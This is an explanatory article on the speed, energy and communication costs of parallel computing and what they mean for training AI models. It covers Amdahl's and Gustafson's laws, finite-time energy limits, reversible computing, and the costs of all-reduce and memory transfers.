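# The energy and coordination costs of parallel computing, and the limits they set on AI

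## What is gained and spent when a computation is split?

Parallel computing is the use of several processors on one task at the same time. A processor is a device that carries out operations, which are elementary steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Most very large computations now run this way, from weather forecasts to the training of AI models, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Computations are split so that they finish sooner, and computer scientists measure the gain by the speedup, which is the time a computation takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many.

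Ten processors do not normally give a speedup of ten. A lecture at TU Delft describes a program that runs for 100 seconds on one processor. Ten processors would make it ten times faster if it could be split into completely independent pieces. Specialists call such work "embarrassingly parallel". For example, a researcher who repeats a simulation with a thousand different random inputs can hand the runs to a thousand machines and collect the answers at the end. In most work, some steps need the results of earlier steps. Those steps are serial work, while steps that can run at the same time are parallel work. Splitting a computation also adds operations, data transfers and waiting, which together are called its overhead. Data must go out to the machines, results must come back, and machines that finish early must wait for the rest.

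Splitting a computation trades time against space and energy, where space means hardware, both processors and the memory that holds their data. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, and energy is power multiplied by time. A processor that draws 100 watts and takes ten hours to finish a job uses one kilowatt-hour. Ten such processors draw ten times the power, but if they finish the job in one hour, they use the same amount of energy. If overhead stretches that hour to an hour and a half at full draw, they use 1.5 kilowatt-hours. Splitting a computation can also reduce energy use, because circuits that run more slowly can use less energy per operation.

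Amdahl (1967), a computer designer then at IBM, estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver about 1.8 times the performance. The extra 0.2 would go into the switches that connect the processors to the memory. Performance would fall short of double because the processors would sometimes try to use the same part of the memory at once.

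### Work and the longest chain

How well a computation will split can largely be predicted from two numbers. The work, W, is the total number of operations. The longest serial chain, S, is the number of operations in the longest sequence where each needs the result of the one before (textbooks call it the span, or the critical path). *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025), a set of lecture notes from New York University, derives the limits from these two numbers. If every operation takes one unit of time, P processors can do at most P operations per unit, so the job takes at least W/P. It also takes at least S, because no operation can begin before its inputs exist. A single processor would take W, so the speedup from adding processors can never exceed W/S, however many there are.

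Those are lower limits on the time. There is an upper limit too, and it is surprisingly close. As long as no processor sits idle while an operation is ready for it, P processors need at most

W/P + S

units of time. Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture at MIT, proves this in two lines. At any moment either at least P operations are ready or fewer than P are. When at least P are ready, the processors complete P of them, and this can happen at most W/P times before the work runs out. When fewer are ready, the processors complete all of them, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one, and this can happen at most S times. Since W/P + S is never more than twice the larger of its two terms, even this crude policy of keeping everyone busy comes within a factor of two of the best possible schedule.

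A processor that adds 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total does 1,023 additions. Each addition needs the total before it, so W and S are both 1,023 and extra processors don't help. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the 512 results in pairs, and so on, still takes 1,023 additions, but the longest chain of dependent additions is only ten, so the speedup could reach about 102. The length of the chain depends on the method as well as the problem, and much of the ingenuity in parallel computing goes into finding methods with shorter chains.

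With 64 processors, the pairwise method takes 21 steps, a speedup of nearly 49. This is between the limits of 16 and 26 steps that the formulas give. Using 64 processors for 21 steps takes up 1,344 processor-steps, but there are only 1,023 additions to do. About a quarter of the processor-steps are therefore idle, all of them in the last rounds, when there are too few numbers left to keep every processor busy. Chen advises programmers to aim for a W/S about ten times the number of processors. Here it is less than twice that number, so this much idle time is to be expected.

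Even the upper limit, W/P + S, is optimistic. It comes from a lemma that Brent proved in 1974 in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*. The limit includes the waiting that the chain imposes, but Brent said that he ignored the time for fetching data, storing results and communicating between processors. It also takes W as given, though dividing a computation adds to W. Chen shows that a program which splits a long loop into pieces uses extra operations to do the splitting, and that larger pieces reduce these operations but lengthen the chain.

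### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The best-known result in the field is older and rougher. Suppose a fraction f of a computation is serial and the rest divides perfectly among P processors. If one processor takes one unit of time, P processors take f + (1 − f)/P, and so

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/P).

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a computation that must run serially limits the speedup from adding processors. If 1% of the work is serial, 100 processors give a speedup of about 50, so half the processor time is wasted. Ten thousand processors give a speedup of about 99. The speedup can never exceed 100, because adding processors doesn't shorten the serial work. Going from 100 to 10,000 processors halves the running time but uses about fifty times as many processor-hours.

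Amdahl's 1967 paper contains no equation, and its figures for sequential work were much higher than 1%. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were for what he called data management housekeeping, which appeared sequential. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but probably not cut it to a third. This limited throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

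Twenty-one years later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to refute Amdahl's law. Three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula limits programs with those shares to speedups of between about 110 and 200. Major newspapers ran stories suggesting that Sandia had disproved a basic law of computing, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a research report from May 1988.

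Sandia had done nothing of the kind, since Amdahl's law is a piece of arithmetic. Gustafson's quarrel was with the way people applied it. The formula holds the problem fixed while the machine grows, and he remarked that hardly anyone does this outside academic research. People who get a larger machine run a larger problem: they refine the grid of a simulation, or follow it for more timesteps. What stays roughly constant is how long they are prepared to wait. In his programs the serial part, such as loading the program and starting up, did not grow with the problem, while the parallel part grew in proportion to the number of processors. If f′ is the serial share of the time *on the parallel machine*, the speedup becomes

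scaled speedup = f′ + (1 − f′) × P.

The one-processor time behind this figure is a calculation. It is the time a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problem.

| Processors | Speedup on a fixed problem (Amdahl, f = 1%) | Processor-hours per hour of one-processor work (same case) | Speedup on a problem that grows (Gustafson, f′ = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 99 |
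| 1,000 | 91 | 11 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 101 | 9,900 |

The columns for Amdahl and Gustafson differ because "1%" means different things in them. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, a later analysis, points out that Gustafson redefined the serial percentage relative to the running time on many processors. One per cent of a run on 10,000 processors is about a millionth of the time that one processor would need for the same job. With a serial fraction of a millionth, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 9,900. The two formulas are therefore consistent, and the dispute is over what stays fixed, which is the size of the problem for Amdahl and the running time for Gustafson.

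Both situations occur in AI. Amdahl's law applies when a developer wants to train an existing model in a day instead of a month. Using a larger cluster to train a larger model in the same three months is closer to Gustafson's case. But Gustafson also assumed that the serial part stays constant as the problem grows, and whether that holds for AI depends on how training works.

### What happens in a training run

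A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers so that the output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the process is a loop:

1. A batch of text goes in. The tokens pass through the layers from first to last, and the model produces a probability for every possible next token. This is the forward pass.
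2. The program compares these predictions with the tokens that actually came next and computes the error.
3. The program goes back through the layers from last to first and works out, for each parameter, how a small change would raise or lower the error. This is the backward pass, and its results are the gradients.
4. If many machines have each processed a share of the batch, each holds gradients for its own share only. The machines combine them in an all-reduce, an exchange after which every machine holds the sum.
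5. Every parameter moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The next batch goes in.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) typically trained their models for 250,000 trips round this loop, with about half a million tokens in each batch. A batch is easy to split because its passages of text are independent, but the trips must run in order because each batch depends on the parameters produced by the one before. Within each trip, each layer also depends on the output of the previous layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, treat these dependencies between batches and between layers as the central obstacle to larger training runs.

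Layers and updates together form the longest serial chain in training, which takes roughly the number of updates multiplied by the time for one trip through all the layers and back. If each trip took at least a second, 250,000 of them would take at least almost three days, however many chips were used. Gustafson's condition therefore holds in training only to the extent that developers can make the problem larger with wider layers and bigger batches rather than more layers and updates. Bigger batches reduce the number of updates for the same data, but beyond a certain size they stop helping much.

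### Counting the arithmetic and the waiting

The arithmetic in a training run is easy to estimate. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning an addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the corresponding rate, operations per second. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each matrix multiplication on the way forward gives rise to two of the same size on the way back: one for the gradients of the parameters, one for the signal to the layer below. The total is 6, and hence the rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues:

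training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters. Each token passes through only some of the model's specialised sub-networks, so only 23.4 billion parameters are active for any one token. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameter count, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, excluding later training.

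The rule is approximate. It omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and this part grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a 32-layer model that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, and about 22% of this is the omitted attention term. Researchers also differ over whether to count the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

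Converting FLOP to days requires the speed of the chips. The same paper gives the peak speed of an NVIDIA GB200 chip as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, eight times the figure that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) used for the older A100. At peak speed, one GB200 would need about 42 years to do Beam's pre-training arithmetic, and a thousand would need 15 and a half days.

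No cluster runs at its chips' peak arithmetic rate. Utilisation is the share of that rate that goes into the model's own computation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, computes it as the observed model FLOP/s divided by the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical thousand chips would need 39 days instead of the 15 and a half they would need at peak.

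Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the measure used here, is stricter than a measure of how busy the chips are. It is calculated from the number of tokens processed per second and the FLOP that each token requires, so it excludes operations that a chip repeats to save memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip slowed by its own memory can still register as busy while its utilisation falls. For the 32-layer model above, including the attention term in the formula raises the reported utilisation by 29% at the same speed, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

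Much of the shortfall comes from moving data, and the time that takes depends on two properties of a link. Bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message or operation completes, however small it is. The time for a message is roughly the latency plus its size divided by the bandwidth. On a link with a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second and a latency of ten microseconds, a hundred gigabytes of gradients take two seconds to send, and the latency is negligible. A one-kilobyte message takes about ten microseconds, nearly all of it latency, so ten times the bandwidth would hardly speed it up. In those ten microseconds, an idle GB200 chip could have done 25 billion operations.

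## Why can many slow processors use less energy than one fast one?

Many processors can use less energy than one because each can run more slowly while the machine still meets the same deadline. Splitting a job among processors that all run at full power saves no energy, even without overhead. The size of the saving depends on how steeply energy use rises with speed and on how much of the work can be divided.

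### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 330 kelvin (57 °C), a typical temperature for a busy processor, the limit is about 3.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

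Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, illustrate erasing a bit with a single particle in a cylinder. The bit is 1 if the particle is in the top half and 0 if it is in the bottom half. Pushing a piston down to the middle erases the bit, because the particle ends up in the bottom half wherever it started. Halving the gas's volume at a constant temperature takes kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the cylinder as heat. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting the gas expand again just as slowly recovers all of that work. A fast piston takes more work, and expansion can't recover the excess.

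The Landauer limit is therefore the price for an infinitely slow machine. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, give the cost of an operation that takes a time τ as

kT ln 2 + a/τ,

where a is a constant that depends on the hardware. Halving the time doubles the second term. This relation describes the most efficient way to carry out the operation in the time allowed, and a clumsier process costs more.

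To estimate *a* for electronics, Konopik and colleagues used published measurements of Intel's Xeon Phi, a processor with 60 cores and a clock rate of 1.09 GHz (1.09 billion cycles per second). It used about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit operation, from which they estimated *a* to be 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds. Their figures give about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰, but the difference hardly matters when the effects are factors of thousands or millions. With their value of *a*, the second term exceeds the Landauer limit when an operation takes less than about three seconds. At a billion operations per second, it is about three billion times the limit.

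### Serial and parallel machines with the same deadline

Suppose that N operations must finish by a deadline D. A serial computer does them one at a time, so each gets a time of D/N. An ideal parallel computer has one processor for every operation, so each operation can take the whole of D. The energy per operation is then

serial: kT ln 2 + aN/D

parallel: kT ln 2 + a/D.

As the problem grows, the serial machine uses more energy per operation, but the parallel machine does not. If the problem doubles in size, the parallel machine uses twice the energy. The serial machine must do twice as many operations, each in half the time, so at ordinary speeds it uses four times the energy.

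The same arithmetic gives the largest problem each machine can solve on a fixed power supply. At ordinary speeds the Landauer term is negligible for the serial machine, so its power is a(N/D)², and the largest N grows with the square root of the power. For the parallel machine, N grows in direct proportion to the power. With one watt for one second, the serial machine can do 10¹⁰ operations and the parallel one about 7.6 × 10¹⁹. Raising the power to a hundred watts multiplies the serial machine's total by ten and the parallel machine's by a hundred.

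The table applies these formulas to a billion operations in one second. Its third row anticipates the case of partly serial work.

| Machine | Finite-time energy per operation (joules) | Total energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| One processor at 1 GHz | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| A thousand processors at 1 MHz | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| One processor per operation, 1% of the work serial | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| A billion processors at 1 Hz | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

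In theory, a billion processors each performing one operation per second use about 760 million times less energy than one processor running at 1 GHz. Their energy use is within a factor of about four of the Landauer limit.

### Serial work and overhead

Few computations divide completely. Let s be the share of the operations that must run one after another, and p = 1 − s the share that can run at the same time. The machine can divide the deadline between the two phases as it likes. If the serial phase lasts D₁, its sN operations dissipate a(sN)²/D₁. In the parallel phase, of length D₂, every operation has its own processor, and together they dissipate apN/D₂. Lengthening one phase saves energy there and costs energy in the other. The total is smallest when D₁ and D₂ are in the ratio of s√N to √p, which gives the formula of Konopik and colleagues for one processor per parallel operation:

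energy per operation = kT ln 2 + (a/D)(s√N + √p)².

For a billion operations, √N is about 31,600, so a serial share of 1% makes the squared bracket about 100,000. The finite-time dissipation is therefore about 100,000 times that of the ideal parallel machine, but still about 10,000 times less than for fully serial work. The best schedule gives the ten million serial operations 99.7% of the second and runs the other 990 million all at once in the remaining three milliseconds.

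If 1% of a program's operations must run in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 100. The limit on the energy saving is the square of that, a factor of 10,000, because there are a hundred times fewer operations to do in sequence and each can take a hundred times longer. But the energy per operation no longer stays constant as the problem grows. With a fixed serial share s, it eventually rises as s²N, in proportion to the problem size N, as it does on a serial machine. It stays near the ideal only if the serial share shrinks as the problem grows, as it did in Gustafson's physics programs.

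Overhead raises the cost in two ways. Suppose that each useful operation brings r overhead operations with it. Each processor then has 1 + r times as much to do by the same deadline, and if there are no more processors to add, it must also work 1 + r times faster. The energy per useful operation becomes

(1 + r) × [kT ln 2 + (a/D)(1 + r)].

If overhead doubles the number of operations, the finite-time dissipation quadruples. The largest overhead that Konopik and colleagues plot, fifty extra operations for each useful one, raises it about 2,600-fold. For a billion operations, the parallel machine still dissipates about 380,000 times less than the serial one. For small problems the serial machine can dissipate less, since it has no overhead and doesn't have to run very fast.

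Overhead is a more serious problem when it grows faster than the number of processors. Suppose that n processors need about n^x overhead operations in total. Because the number of processors is proportional to N, r grows as N^(x−1). The dissipation per useful operation is proportional to the square of r, so it grows as N^(2x−2), while the serial machine's grows as N. These rates are equal when 2x − 2 = 1, or x = 3/2, so parallel computing keeps its advantage on large problems as long as the overhead grows more slowly than n^(3/2).

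Sending data to each of n processors and collecting the results takes a number of operations proportional to n. But if every processor has to send a message to every other, the number of messages grows as n², and on large problems the parallel machine uses more energy than the serial one.

### Voltage and frequency in real chips

Running an electronic chip faster takes more energy per operation, mainly because it requires a higher voltage. Each operation charges and discharges small capacitors, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage V. At a clock frequency f, the power is therefore proportional to V²f. Lowering the frequency alone reduces power but not the energy per operation, because the work takes longer. Lowering the voltage too reduces the energy per operation, and a slower clock allows this because the transistors have more time to switch.

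*GreenLLM* (2025), a paper on the energy that chips use to run language models, assumes that voltage is roughly proportional to frequency, so power rises with the cube of frequency and energy per operation with the square. Under this assumption, a chip at half speed draws an eighth of the power, and two of them match the throughput of one chip at full speed while using a quarter of the energy. Konopik and colleagues note that the rapid growth of power with clock speed led the chip industry over the past two decades to seek performance from more processors working in parallel.

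The steeper rule also changes the limit on overhead. If energy per operation rises as the square of speed, the serial machine's energy per operation grows as N². The parallel figure grows as r³, or N^(3x−3), because there are r times as many operations and each uses r² times as much energy. The two are equal when x is 5/3, the exponent Konopik and colleagues give for current electronics. An earlier version of their work, *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2021), points out that steeper laws generally favour the parallel machine, because its energy per operation stays independent of problem size while the serial machine's climbs faster.

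Measurements on chips also show energy savings at lower clock speeds, but the savings are far smaller. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, lowered the clock speeds of NVIDIA H100 and GB200 chips during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model writes responses and then learns from their scores. By default the chips ran near their peak frequency, which is 1,980 MHz on the H100. The largest saving was 28.2% of chip energy per token, with a 0.4% loss of throughput. It came on a cluster where 8 H100s generated responses at 1,500 MHz and 32 trained the model on those responses at 1,200 MHz.

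If voltage had fallen in proportion to frequency, energy per operation would have dropped by 43% on the generating chips and 63% on the training chips. Some of the saving that Sharma and colleagues did measure has little to do with slower arithmetic. Each group of chips spent part of its time waiting for the other, and a waiting chip uses less power at a lower clock speed. When the same chips took turns generating and training, the savings in their representative runs were only 5 to 12%.

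Slowing a chip's clock saves energy only up to a point. At the lowest setting that Sharma and colleagues tried with separate groups of chips, slower execution cancelled much of the saving. In *GreenLLM*'s measurements of the stage in which a model reads its prompt, energy use was lowest at 0.95 to 1.05 GHz, on chips with a maximum of 1.41 GHz, and rose at lower and higher speeds. For the training of small models on small devices, *Energy-Efficient GPU DVFS for Fine-Tuning of SLMs on Resource-constrained Embedded Devices* (2026) reports that energy use was usually lowest between 510 and 816 MHz, with a maximum of 1,300 MHz. Chips draw some power however slowly they run, partly because current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off, so a job that takes longer loses more energy to leakage. Voltage also has a minimum, below which transistors stop switching reliably.

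### How far the model can be trusted

The billion processors at 1 Hz are therefore an extrapolation that no present chip could match. Konopik and colleagues obtained *a* from one processor at one clock speed, by assigning all of its measured energy to the finite-time term. That measurement is no evidence that the same circuits would use a billionth of the energy per operation at a billionth of the speed. The best clock speeds in the experiments above are between about 40 and 75% of the maximum. Konopik and colleagues include leakage, but they assume that leakage current is proportional to voltage, that voltage falls in step with the clock and that processors enter deep sleep when idle. Leakage then adds the same constant to the energy of every operation on both kinds of machine, so it cannot produce the minimum in energy per operation that real chips show. They acknowledge that leakage current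 may not be proportional to voltage at low power.

The Xeon Phi figure also covers only computation, not transfers to and from memory, which use more energy. Dividing a job among more processors usually means moving more data.

The model has a bigger problem with provisioning, which is the energy used by memory, storage and network equipment that must stay on even while processors sleep. Konopik and colleagues treat it as a fixed amount for the whole job, so its share per operation shrinks toward zero as the job grows. But a machine with a million times as many processors presumably needs much more supporting equipment. In the example of a billion operations, the serial processor uses 0.01 joules in all. The billion slow processors would lose their advantage if the supporting equipment drew just ten trillionths of a watt per processor.

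The parallel formula also assumes that there are as many processors as operations, so the one-watt parallel machine that does 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a second needs 7.6 × 10¹⁹ processors. If the number of processors is fixed, each must run faster as the problem grows, and the energy per operation rises in proportion to N, as it does on a serial machine. Doubling the number of processors halves the finite-time term at any problem size, but someone has to build and pay for them. The model gives good support for the conclusion that running more processors at a moderate speed saves energy where work divides cleanly and chips are available, but it doesn't support the factor of hundreds of millions.

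Condon and colleagues found a case in which the parallel method wastes more energy than the serial one. They compared two circuits that determine whether n random bits are all 1. The parallel circuit combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, while the serial circuit takes in one bit at a time. Both must erase their intermediate results. In the serial circuit, these results soon become almost certain to be 0, and erasing a bit whose value is nearly certain takes almost no energy. The parallel circuit produces many results early, when their values are still uncertain, so erasing them takes more energy. For 1,024 bits, their formulas give an irrecoverable loss of about 506 times kT ln 2 for the parallel circuit and just over twice kT ln 2 for the serial one.

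Condon and colleagues assume that every gate works infinitely slowly and is tuned to the statistics of its inputs, so their comparison leaves out the extra energy needed to run faster. If each erasure used the full kT ln 2, as in the formula of Konopik and colleagues, the two circuits would use the same energy, because they erase the same number of bits. To meet the same deadline, the chain must also run much faster than the tree, since it has about a thousand steps in sequence and the tree has ten. With the value of *a* for electronics, the chain would use less energy than the tree only if the deadline for this tiny calculation were hours long.

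### Does dividing energy among more gates buy more operations?

Another physical limit, on a computer's total speed, is the same whether its energy goes to one logic gate or many. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) derives it from a result in quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to move to a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A logic gate with energy E can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If N gates share that energy equally, each runs at an Nth of that rate, so the total is still 2E/πħ. For a one-kilogram computer that could use all of its mass-energy, the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

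Lloyd's bound is compatible with the parallel advantage because E is the energy a machine contains while it computes, whereas Konopik and colleagues count the energy it loses as heat. A machine could in principle contain a lot of energy and lose very little of it. Dividing a fixed amount of energy among more gates slows each gate and leaves the total rate of operations unchanged, but slower gates can dissipate less energy per operation.

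Both approaches involve the constant a. Konopik and colleagues suggest that its lowest possible value is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, which is 13 orders of magnitude below their figure for electronics. The lowest measured value they know of is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁹, for molecular magnets at about one kelvin. If a reached Planck's constant in hardware at that temperature, running a serial computer faster would take noticeably more energy only above roughly 10 GHz. Below that speed, splitting the work among processors would save little energy. Parallel computing has a large energy advantage today because present electronics is so far from this limit.

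### What reversible computing changes

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. An AND gate loses information, since three of the four pairs of inputs give 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any computation with reversible steps alone. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the computation backwards to undo the intermediate results instead of erasing them.

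Reversible computing removes the Landauer term, kT ln 2, but not the finite-time term, a/τ. At 1 GHz on present electronics, it would save about one part in three billion. For the billion processors at 1 Hz, the Landauer term is about a quarter of the energy, but running backwards doubles the number of steps. With the same processors and deadline, each step would have half the time, so the finite-time energy would quadruple if a stayed the same. The reversible machine would then use about three times as much energy in total as the irreversible one, and would use less only if the deadline were longer than about ten seconds.

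*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) works out this tradeoff for machines with limited memory. It treats a computation as a chain of steps in which the machine can store only S intermediate states at once. Making or clearing a state reversibly in finite time dissipates some energy, and erasing a state dissipates the Landauer minimum plus a separate finite-time term. A machine that never erases can complete at most 2^(S−1) steps if it must leave its memory clean. At that limit, being able to store one more state doubles the length of the chain but nearly triples the number of reversible moves.

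The schedule that uses the least energy for a long chain is to repeat a reversible block and erase one state after each block. Suppose that the memory holds four states and that an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible move. The best block then covers four steps with nine reversible moves and one erasure, which averages the energy of 4.25 moves per step. Erasing at every step would use the energy of nine moves per step. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible move, as it can at high clock speeds on some hardware, the machine should erase at every step. Slowing the clock reduces the energy per step, but the remaining erasures set a minimum. With room for four states, that minimum is a quarter of the Landauer limit for erasing one state.

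Reversible logic makes slow, parallel operation more important, because time is the main limitation that remains. Thumann and Soloveichik suggest spreading work over more hardware at a slower clock until the serial parts prevent further division, then applying their schedule to those parts. They do not count the energy used to store bits, distribute the clock signal and move data around the machine.

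Even a perfectly reversible program can waste energy. *Entropy production bounds for systems running computer programs* (Yadav, Caravelli and Wolpert, 2026) derives a minimum loss for machines whose physical processes do not match the statistics of their data. This loss arises when separate parts of a computer work on correlated inputs, because neither part can use what the other holds. It also arises when a clock repeats the same physical process on data whose statistics change from one cycle to the next. Condon and colleagues observe that reversible devices are not ready for widespread use and that most computers still erase information all the time, so for now the problem concerns future hardware.

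## Why can the cost of dividing and recombining work never reach zero?

If an answer depends on data in N different machines, the machines must send at least N − 1 messages. One machine produces the answer, and each of the others must send at least one message, because otherwise its data couldn't affect the answer. A split computation with a single result therefore always has some overhead.

That minimum is tiny for many jobs. Most overhead has other causes: every machine may need the result, memories may be too small to hold all the data, signals take time to travel, and machines finish at different times.

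### Combining partial results

Suppose 1,024 processors add up 1,048,576 numbers, 1,024 each. Each processor does 1,023 additions to get its subtotal, and combining the subtotals takes another 1,023. The total is 1,048,575 additions, as many as one processor would need. Splitting a sum adds no arithmetic, but the processors have to send each other messages and wait for them in rounds.

Adding the subtotals in pairs takes ten rounds, and no method can use fewer additions or rounds. Each addition replaces two numbers with one, so it reduces how many remain by only one. Each round can at most double the number of subtotals that a result depends on, so after nine rounds a result can depend on at most 512.

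Ten rounds may look negligible beside a million additions, but each round includes a message. Suppose that an addition takes a nanosecond and a message takes ten microseconds. One processor needs about 1,049 microseconds for the whole sum, and P processors need about

1,049/P + 10 log₂P microseconds.

The sum takes 101 microseconds with 1,024 processors, a speedup of about ten, but only 76 microseconds with 64. Adding processors beyond 64 makes the sum slower.

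### Returning the sum to every machine

Often every machine needs the total before it can continue, as with the gradients in training. This exchange, the all-reduce, takes at least 2(N − 1) messages. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove it for messages that each carry one partial sum:

1. List the messages in order. No machine can have the complete sum before message number N − 1, because joining N dots takes N − 1 lines. That message can complete the sum only at the machine that receives it.
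2. The other N − 1 machines still lack part of the sum, so each of them must receive at least one more message.
3. The total is at least (N − 1) + (N − 1).

With four machines, A can send its number to B, B can add its own number and send the sum to C, and C can add its number and send the new sum to D. After three messages D has the total, and three more messages take it to A, B and C.

Each machine therefore receives on average 2(N − 1)/N words for every word in the array. For a hundred gigabytes of gradients, that is almost 200 gigabytes per machine, whether the cluster has a hundred machines or a hundred thousand. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that the network can roughly halve the traffic into the chips by doing the adding itself. Each chip then sends its numbers once and receives the total once, while the network equipment receives the other messages.

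The minimum grows only in proportion to N, so it is well within the n^(3/2) limit that overhead must stay within for parallel machines to keep their energy advantage.

### Rings and trees

In a ring all-reduce, each of N machines sends data only to the next machine round the ring. Each machine divides its array into N segments. At each step, every machine passes on one segment, and the next machine adds its own values for that segment. After N − 1 steps, each machine has one finished segment of the sum, and after another N − 1, every machine has all of them. This keeps every link busy and minimizes traffic, but it takes 2(N − 1) steps, each with its own latency.

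In a tree, machines pass whole arrays up towards a root, which sends the total back down. For 1,024 machines this takes about 20 steps, compared with 2,046 for the ring. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), the total traffic is the same for both, at 2(N − 1) times the size of the array for N machines. But a simple tree is slower for large arrays, because at each step a few links carry whole arrays while the rest are idle.

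For latency α, bandwidth B and an array of size M, the costs that *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) lists for the two methods give

ring: 2(N − 1)α + [2(N − 1)/N] × M/B

tree: 2 log₂N × (α + M/B).

The table applies these formulas to 1,024 machines with a latency of ten microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second.

| Size of array | Ring | Simple tree |
|---|---|---|
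| 1 kilobyte | 20 milliseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 1 gigabyte | 60 milliseconds | 400 milliseconds |
| 100 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, found the same pattern when they measured NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL. On 16 nodes of a Swiss supercomputer, the ring was faster for large messages and the tree for small ones. NCCL improves on the simple tree by running two trees at once. Machines at the bottom of one tree, which have little to pass on, are almost all in the interior of the other. According to *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning*, this arrangement achieves full bandwidth, and its latency grows only with the logarithm of N.

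The latency of a single message also trades off against bandwidth. NCCL's protocol for large transfers takes about six microseconds per hop and comes close to the link's peak bandwidth. Another takes about one microsecond because it sends a four-byte flag with every four bytes of data, which lets the receiver use the data at once. It reaches only 25 to 50% of peak bandwidth, according to Hu and colleagues.

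Extra traffic can also reduce the number of rounds. In recursive doubling, machines exchange sums in pairs, then each exchanges its new sum with a machine from another pair, and so on. After ten rounds, all 1,024 machines have the total. As *Node-Aware Improvements to Allreduce* (2019) notes, this is the fewest rounds possible, but it takes 10,240 messages, five times the minimum. Every machine could instead send its data directly to every other. *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) calculates that this would halve the minimum number of steps compared with the usual two-phase methods, but multiply the minimum transfer time by half the number of machines, or 512 for 1,024 machines.

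Finding the fastest all-reduce for an arbitrary network is still largely an open problem, according to *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023). Better methods may bring real networks closer to the lower bounds but cannot go below them.

### Limited memory

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers, but the two matrices have only 2n² entries, so each entry is used n times. If a processor can't hold everything in its memory, it has to fetch some entries repeatedly.

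Hong and Kung analysed this problem in 1981 as a game with pebbles. A red pebble marks a value in fast memory and a blue pebble marks a value in slow memory. The player has only S red pebbles, can compute a value only when all its inputs have red pebbles, and pays for every transfer between the two memories. Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, use a later version of the resulting bound, which is at least

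2n³/√S − 3S

transfers. For matrices with 10,000 rows and a fast memory of a million numbers, this is about two billion transfers, nearly seven times the number of entries in the two matrices and their product. Four times as much memory would halve the number of transfers.

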